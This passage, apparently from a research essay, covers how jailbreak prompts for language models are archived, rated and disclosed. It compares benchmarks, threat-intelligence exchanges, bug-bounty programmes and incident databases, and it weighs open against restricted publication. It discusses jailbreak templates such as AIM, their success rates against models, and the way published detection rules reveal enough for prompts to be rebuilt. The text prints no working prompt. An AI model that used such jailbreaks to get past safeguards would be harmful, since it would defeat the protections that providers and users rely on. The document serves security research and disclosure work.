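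A proper estimate would need membership and posting figures for the same Discord servers from before and after 18 December. It would also need a way to recognise people who changed their names, and a comparison with servers unrelated to jailbreaks, since Discord might have been growing anyway. Server owners may have the figures, but they have little reason to publish them.

Archives of public Reddit posts can't record what members share after moving to invitation-only servers. In 2023, some users on these servers were already asking others not to repost prompts publicly. If more prompts now start there, the delay between a prompt's first use and its first public copy may have grown since 2023.

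## Shared collections and who may see them, 2024–2026

Web archives copy whatever is public, but researchers and security organisations have also built collections specifically for attack prompts. These can preserve details that a saved forum page lacks, such as a model's response and the version that produced it. Some collections are open to everyone, and others only to members or paying customers.

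Five examples show how shared collections differ. JailbreakBench is a research benchmark with a public archive of attacks. PromptIntel, which the security researcher Roccia (2025) had announced by mid-October 2025, is a community database of malicious prompts. 0DIN is a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for reports of flaws in AI models. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs a scheme for sharing anonymised reports of AI security incidents. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm.

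| Collection | What one record covers | Identifier and dates | Who can read the prompts | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | One attack on one model for one harmful request | Attack, model and request number; publication date of the attack | Anyone | Version 1.0.0, from June 2024, was still the latest in August 2025 |
| PromptIntel | One malicious prompt | Unique code; date of entry | Users with an access key | In use after November 2025 |
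| 0DIN | One flaw, often in several models | Unique code; weekly versions of the public dataset | Mainly paying customers | Weekly releases announced in May 2026 |
| MITRE's sharing scheme | One event at an organisation | Standard security format | Members receive anonymised data, which may not include prompts | No activity figures published |
| AI Incident Database | One event and the reports about it | Incident number; date of the event | Anyone, if a report happens to quote one | Accepting reports |

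### JailbreakBench's archive

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) created *JailbreakBench* to make jailbreak results repeatable, because many papers had withheld their prompts and prompt-sharing websites had gone offline. They began with 100 harmful requests, each with a fixed number. For each attack, model and request, the archive stores the full prompt, the model's response and a verdict on whether the response was harmful. It also keeps the attack's settings and the number of queries it took. Contributors must include their prompts and can't submit only a success rate.

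Each record contains the whole message, including the payload. For JailbreakChat, the researchers combined its most popular template, AIM, with all 100 requests, so that template appears in 100 records for each model.

The dates also need care. The JailbreakBench leaderboard lists 1 March 2023 for AIM, but one of the results with that date is for Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, so the date must refer to the attack rather than the test.

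Ecosyste.ms, an index of open source software, recorded a change to the archive on 6 November 2024. In August 2025, it listed the benchmark's June 2024 code as the latest release. Contributors can add prompts without a new release, so the lack of a newer one doesn't show that the archive had stopped growing.

### Exchanges for malicious prompts

PromptIntel serves security staff who want to recognise an attack. The software company dogesec published a sample record that PromptIntel created on 5 November 2025. The record contains the prompt's full text, a title, the contributor's name, a severity rating and the content hashes of six malware files. An investigator who finds one of those files could use its hash to connect it to the prompt.

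The same record would be of little use for repeating a test. It lists the model only as "GPT-4", without a version, and has no response, success rate, link to an original source or date for the last sighting. The prompt is a request for code to control a computer remotely, with no jailbreak around it, so it is only a payload. Because PromptIntel includes records like this one, a count of its records would be a poor estimate of the number of jailbreak prompts.

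dogesec converts such records to STIX, a standard format for describing cyber threats, to move them between security programs. STIX had no object for prompts, so the company made one. dogesec keeps each prompt's text in one object and the analyst's judgement, including a confidence score from 0 to 100, in another. An analyst who later learns that a prompt is harmless can lower the score without changing the text.

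But the conversion introduces two possible errors. It fills the confidence field with the prompt's average user rating. Nobody had rated the sample, so its average was 0, and a reader of the converted record could mistake missing ratings for strong doubt. The conversion also treats the warning as valid from the date the prompt was added to PromptIntel, although people may have used the prompt long before then.

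A STIX search for a prompt's exact text fails if someone changes a word, as does a content hash. PromptIntel therefore attaches rules for NOVA, a program that looks for keywords, compares meanings and can use a language model to evaluate the text. Filigran's connector, which imports PromptIntel records into the security platform OpenCTI, creates an exact-text search for every prompt and adds the NOVA rule where one exists. The search will still miss edited copies of prompts that have no rule. OpenCTI's scores combine severity with users' ratings, so a low score may mean that a prompt is fairly harmless or that people distrust the entry.

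0DIN records more about testing. It says its reports contain sample prompts and responses, scores for individual models, and a measure of how much the result depends on temperature. Each report has a unique code, which would stay the same if the prompt's title changed. Thal (2026) explains in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* that the programme has also released a weekly public dataset since May 2026, with numbered versions and copies on two other sites. A collector who keeps the old versions can see when an entry appeared or changed.

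When MITRE launched its incident-sharing scheme in October 2024, anyone could submit an incident, but only trusted contributors would receive the shared data. SecurityWeek reports that organisations are considered for membership after they submit an incident. Anonymising the reports encourages companies to contribute, but it can also remove the names and dates needed to connect two incidents.

MITRE also publishes ATLAS, an open catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes monthly updates and more than 20 new case studies, but does not report how many incidents members have exchanged. ATLAS can help a collector describe the technique behind a prompt, but two prompts that use the same technique may have nothing else in common.

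### Why incident databases hold few prompts

An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. If someone posts a jailbreak prompt and nobody is known to have misused it, there may be no incident to record. A single incident may also involve a dozen prompts, and news reports about it may quote none of them.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The AI Incident Database and two similar collections also accept reports of hazards that have not yet caused harm, so a jailbreak prompt could qualify. The shortest reporting form has seven fields and MITRE's has 53. Most forms record the model only by name, without its version or whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product.

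Only two of the 12 forms include a question about whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or is about to. One is from Google and the other is from the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established body that helps companies handle software flaws. This question is one of the most useful for someone tracking a prompt, because the answer can separate the date of discovery from the date when strangers could first copy the text.

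### One record, step by step

None of these collections combines everything that a prompt's history requires. An invented example shows what a fuller record could look like.

Suppose a collector checks a forum every Friday. On 6 March 2026 the collector finds a 600-character jailbreak prompt called Lamplighter, in a post dated 2 March. The collector creates Record A by saving the text with a blank for the payload, computing its content hash and storing a snapshot of the page.

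The text has a similarity of 0.72 to a prompt from January. The two came from different accounts, and neither post mentions the other, so the collector links them with medium confidence and notes the reason. A similarity of 0.72 doesn't mean a 72% chance of copying.

The collector then tests Lamplighter on an invented model, the 10 February version of Larch 2. Six of ten payloads produce a harmful response with the prompt, compared with one without it. The collector publishes the record but makes people apply for the text.

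| Field | Record A, 6 March | Record A after a rename, 13 March | Record B for the edited text, 27 March | Both records after the removal, 10 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | 7c1e… | Unchanged | b204… | Unchanged |
| Family link | January prompt; medium confidence | Unchanged | Record A; high confidence | Unchanged |
| Names used | Lamplighter | Lamplighter, Night Watch | Night Watch | Unchanged |
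| First sighting | 6 March | Unchanged | 27 March | Unchanged |
| Last sighting | 6 March | 13 March | 27 March | A: 20 March; B: 3 April |
| Archive copy | 6 March | 6 and 13 March | 27 March | Unchanged |
| Model version tested | Larch 2, 10 February | Unchanged | None | Unchanged |
| Result | 6 of 10; 1 of 10 without the prompt | Unchanged | Not tested | Unchanged |
| Access | Text on request | Unchanged | Text on request | Unchanged |

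On 13 March the post has a new title, Night Watch, but the same text. The hash still matches, so the collector adds the second name and keeps the first. A search for either name will now find the record.

By 27 March the author has replaced one six-letter word. If that takes six single-character changes, the similarity is 1 − 6/600, or 0.99, but the hash is completely different. The collector creates Record B and links it to Record A with high confidence, because the new text is in the same post. The collector last found the old text on 20 March, so the author made the change within the following week.

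The test result, "6 of 10", stays with Record A. Copying it into Record B would report a test that was never run on that version. Changing a single word can affect whether a model refuses, and the author may have made the change because the old version had stopped working.

The collector last saw the post on 3 April and finds it gone on 10 April, so it disappeared between those dates, but the cause is unknown. The record should say "missing" until there is evidence that a moderator or the author deleted it. If a stranger posts the edited text elsewhere in May, Record B gets a later sighting and a second address, and Record A does not change.

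### When a saved prompt can't be tested

Suppose the provider of Larch 2 replaces the model in May but keeps the name. The collector repeats the test, and none of the ten payloads works. This would seem to contradict the first result if Record A didn't also give the version and date, which show that the two tests used different models. Nobody outside the company can repeat the first test after the replacement.

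A provider can also change a test's result without replacing the model, by updating the separate classifiers that many hosted models use to block dangerous requests. Anthropic warns that the classifiers around its Claude Fable 5 model may change over time. A record therefore needs the test date even when it has an exact version number.

JailbreakBench reduces this problem by testing two models that anyone can download, Vicuna and Llama 2, alongside dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers with copies of Vicuna and Llama 2 can rerun the attacks on them for as long as the software works, but they depend on OpenAI to keep the GPT versions available. The underground services that stopped when OpenAI retired their backend models depended on the company in the same way.

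AIM succeeded with 90% of the requests on Vicuna and none on Llama 2 or either OpenAI model. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was so popular. They tested OpenAI versions from November 2023 and January 2024, so the zeros, like the late JailbreakHub results, don't measure how well AIM worked in early 2023.

JailbreakBench sets the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the answers, and limits responses to 150 tokens by default. It also fixes the system prompt and the chat template, the hidden formatting around each message. Without the same system prompt and template, a later researcher could use the right model and still send it a different input. Even with all these settings fixed, a hosted model may not give exactly the same answer twice.

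Saved responses are useful because people disagree about what counts as success. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority view of three experts. The judge they chose, based on Llama 3, wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless responses and missed 5.5% of harmful ones. An older judge that looked for certain phrases wrongly flagged 64.2% and missed 9.1%.

If 20 of 100 responses were truly harmful and those error rates held, the Llama 3 judge would flag about 19 of the harmful responses and nine of the others, for a success rate of 28%. The older judge would flag about 18 harmful responses and 51 others, for a rate of roughly 70%. Readers need the responses themselves, not just the percentage, to judge them again by either standard. They can do so even if the model that wrote the responses no longer exists.

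The record should also include the number of attempts. If Lamplighter's ten payloads were a random sample, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 31% to 83%. The responses can't remove that uncertainty, and nobody can collect more of them after May.

### The case for open publication

Chao and colleagues make the strongest case for publishing attack prompts in full. Most of the code for generating attacks is already public, so malicious users can make their own prompts. Much of the information a jailbroken model gives is also available through a search engine. Developers can train their models to resist the published prompts, and other researchers can check claims about attacks and defences. The team shared its prompts and results with leading AI companies before releasing them.

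There is some evidence that open publication is useful. Within two months, other researchers had used the prompts in their own work, and Google's Gemini 1.5 team was among the benchmark's early users. Open publication is also the best policy for replication, because anyone can find errors in the benchmark without asking the people who made it.

The argument about misuse is weaker for reusable jailbreak prompts. Chao and colleagues reason that releasing attacks on a limited set of requests adds no new information to the internet. That holds for the stored responses, but a reader can combine a reusable template from the archive with a request that isn't among the 100. The comparison with search engines, made in 2024, also becomes less convincing as models become able to do things a search engine can't, such as finding difficult software flaws.

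The risk of sharing a prompt is lowest when it is old, widely copied and no longer effective, and highest when it is new, works on many requests and is known to few people. A single rule for both kinds would be hard to defend, although an old prompt can still help someone write a new one.

The privacy risk depends on where the prompts came from. A program-generated prompt reveals nothing personal, but a forum post has an account name, and a payload may contain private details. PromptIntel's sample record gives the contributor's full name in one field and an alias in another, so any reader can connect them. The contributor may have chosen this, but someone whose Reddit post was archived usually had no choice.

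Open collections also handle deletion requests badly, because a maintainer can remove an entry but can't recall copies people have already made. Ecosyste.ms counted seven forks of the JailbreakBench archive in November 2024, and there may be any number of private copies. 0DIN's numbered weekly versions have a similar problem, since an entry missing from this week's dataset may still be in last month's.

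### The case for vetted access

Under vetted access, the collector keeps the full records but shows them only to approved people. Maple and colleagues' benchmark works this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose a broader system in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. An independent organisation would receive jailbreaks, check submitters' identities and warn every affected company at once. Researchers could describe their findings publicly after a fix or a limited waiting period, but the full prompts and harmful responses would stay confidential.

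When it works well, this policy allows replication without making working prompts public. It also makes privacy and deletion requests easier to handle, because the collector knows who has received a record and can ask them to delete it. CERT/CC has coordinated the handling of software flaws in a similar way since 1988, which shows that competing companies can accept such an arrangement.

A company that grades jailbreaks of its own model and decides who may see them has a reason to call them minor or to refuse access to its critics. An independent organisation would be better placed to do this, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that participating companies pay for the rewards, which would give those companies some influence. Whoever controls access could also run out of money and close, leaving approved readers with no right to share the material they hold.

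0DIN sells access to its collection. Its *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public reports and 790 hidden ones, so about 10% are public. Customers can see reports hundreds of days before they become public. Free users can read descriptions of the reports, but need a paid plan to see the prompts and responses. The price limits casual access, but it is more likely to exclude a student who wants to check a result than a criminal with money. MITRE's scheme favours organisations that have incidents to report, and independent researchers may have none.

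A restricted collection is also an attractive target. Longpre and colleagues warn that gathering unfixed flaws in one place could help attackers who break in. A single leak could release more working prompts than years of forum posts.

### The case for keeping only hashes or descriptions

The third policy is to publish a hash or a short description and either withhold the text from everyone else or destroy it. This is most justified for material that is unsafe to hold at all. Longpre and colleagues point out that possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even when the purpose is to report them. Vetting people before giving them access does not remove that legal risk. Microsoft left prompts about real people out of its court filings for a related reason.

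Hashes also let two organisations check whether they have the same text without showing it to each other. They need little storage and reveal no account name. If Lamplighter's author asked for deletion, a collector could remove the text and the author's name but keep a hash to detect exact reposts. It is harder to decide whether the request should cover the hash too, because the hash still shows that the text once existed.

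Keeping only hashes severely limits replication, because nobody can test a prompt from its hash. It would also make edited copies hard to recognize. If the collector had kept only the hashes of Records A and B, the one-word edit would look like an unrelated prompt. The stored similarity of 0.99 would remain, but nobody could check it.

A MinHash summary, a short fingerprint used to find near-duplicates, would preserve more information than a hash. If Lamplighter has 100 words, it has 98 runs of three consecutive words, and changing a word in the middle alters three of them. The old and new versions then share 95 of 101 distinct runs, a Jaccard similarity of 0.94. The collector could estimate this similarity from the summaries after deleting both texts. The summaries would not help match a thoroughly rewritten prompt, and short prompts would be as easy to guess as they are with hashes.

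Descriptions are more useful to readers but reveal more. A general label such as "role-playing prompt" reveals almost nothing to an attacker, but it also fits thousands of prompts. A detailed NOVA rule can catch reworded copies, but the rule attached to PromptIntel's sample lists the prompt's important terms and describes the request, so a competent attacker could write something similar from the rule alone.

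### What AI companies accept and share

Many companies still have no clear route for reporting a jailbreak. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws and found that 36% had no established policy. Only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI.

Among the large developers, Anthropic has the most open route for reporting jailbreaks, but only for cyber jailbreaks. In the summer of 2026, it invited security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

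The rules are much stricter for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of both companies that pay for reports of these jailbreaks. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A historian may therefore never learn that such a prompt existed, let alone when it stopped working. Secrecy has an obvious purpose while a jailbreak works, but the reason for withholding even a general description is harder to see once the company has fixed it.

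Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for security flaws. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request. He received only an automated reply. Google relies on feedback buttons and a legal form inside its products, and argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several fields. This one case doesn't show how SpaceXAI treats all reports. Both writers test models for a living, so they have direct experience of the current channels and an interest in better ones.

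The companies share some information under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranged among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one company usually reaches the others.

### Proposals for common reporting in 2026

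In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, the parties had little shared material to refer to. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that Anthropic described the evidence for the jailbreak as only verbal, while the US government relied on a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS proposes that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on other companies' models. This would produce an unusually good record, but the government would decide how much of it the public could see.

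Anthropic and CNAS each propose a way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic's draft scores a cyber jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. CNAS also considers the range of tasks, the danger and the spread, but its fourth measure is whether the jailbreak works in long conversations or when the model acts on its own. A collector can't convert one rating into the other, so they should save the facts behind both.

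Both ratings can change while the prompt stays the same, so a severity level would mean little without a date. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique gets the top score for ease of discovery once it is public, so an archive could raise a jailbreak's severity by publishing it. The score for added ability depends on what other tools can do at the time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that reveals a famous software flaw is serious in 2021 but rates zero today, because every scanner now detects that flaw.

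*Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) describes another draft framework, from NVIDIA and an industry alliance, for reporting and jointly analysing security incidents that involve AI agents. The framework starts from breaches, so, like the incident databases, it may have difficulty with prompts that nobody is known to have misused.

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, comes closest to a common form. A reporter answers at least six questions, and the tool produces a machine-readable file, which it can send to several companies and databases. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) acknowledges that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when the team released the tool on 1 July 2026. The tool doesn't store reports centrally, so if a recipient rejects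 or later deletes one, the reporter may have the only remaining copy.

One of the connections is to CERT/CC, which, according to Carnegie Mellon University, can give a flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for software vulnerabilities. The number would stay the same if a prompt's title or website changed, but it would identify the weakness in the model, not the text that exploits it. Lamplighter and its edited copy could therefore share a number with a prompt someone else wrote independently.
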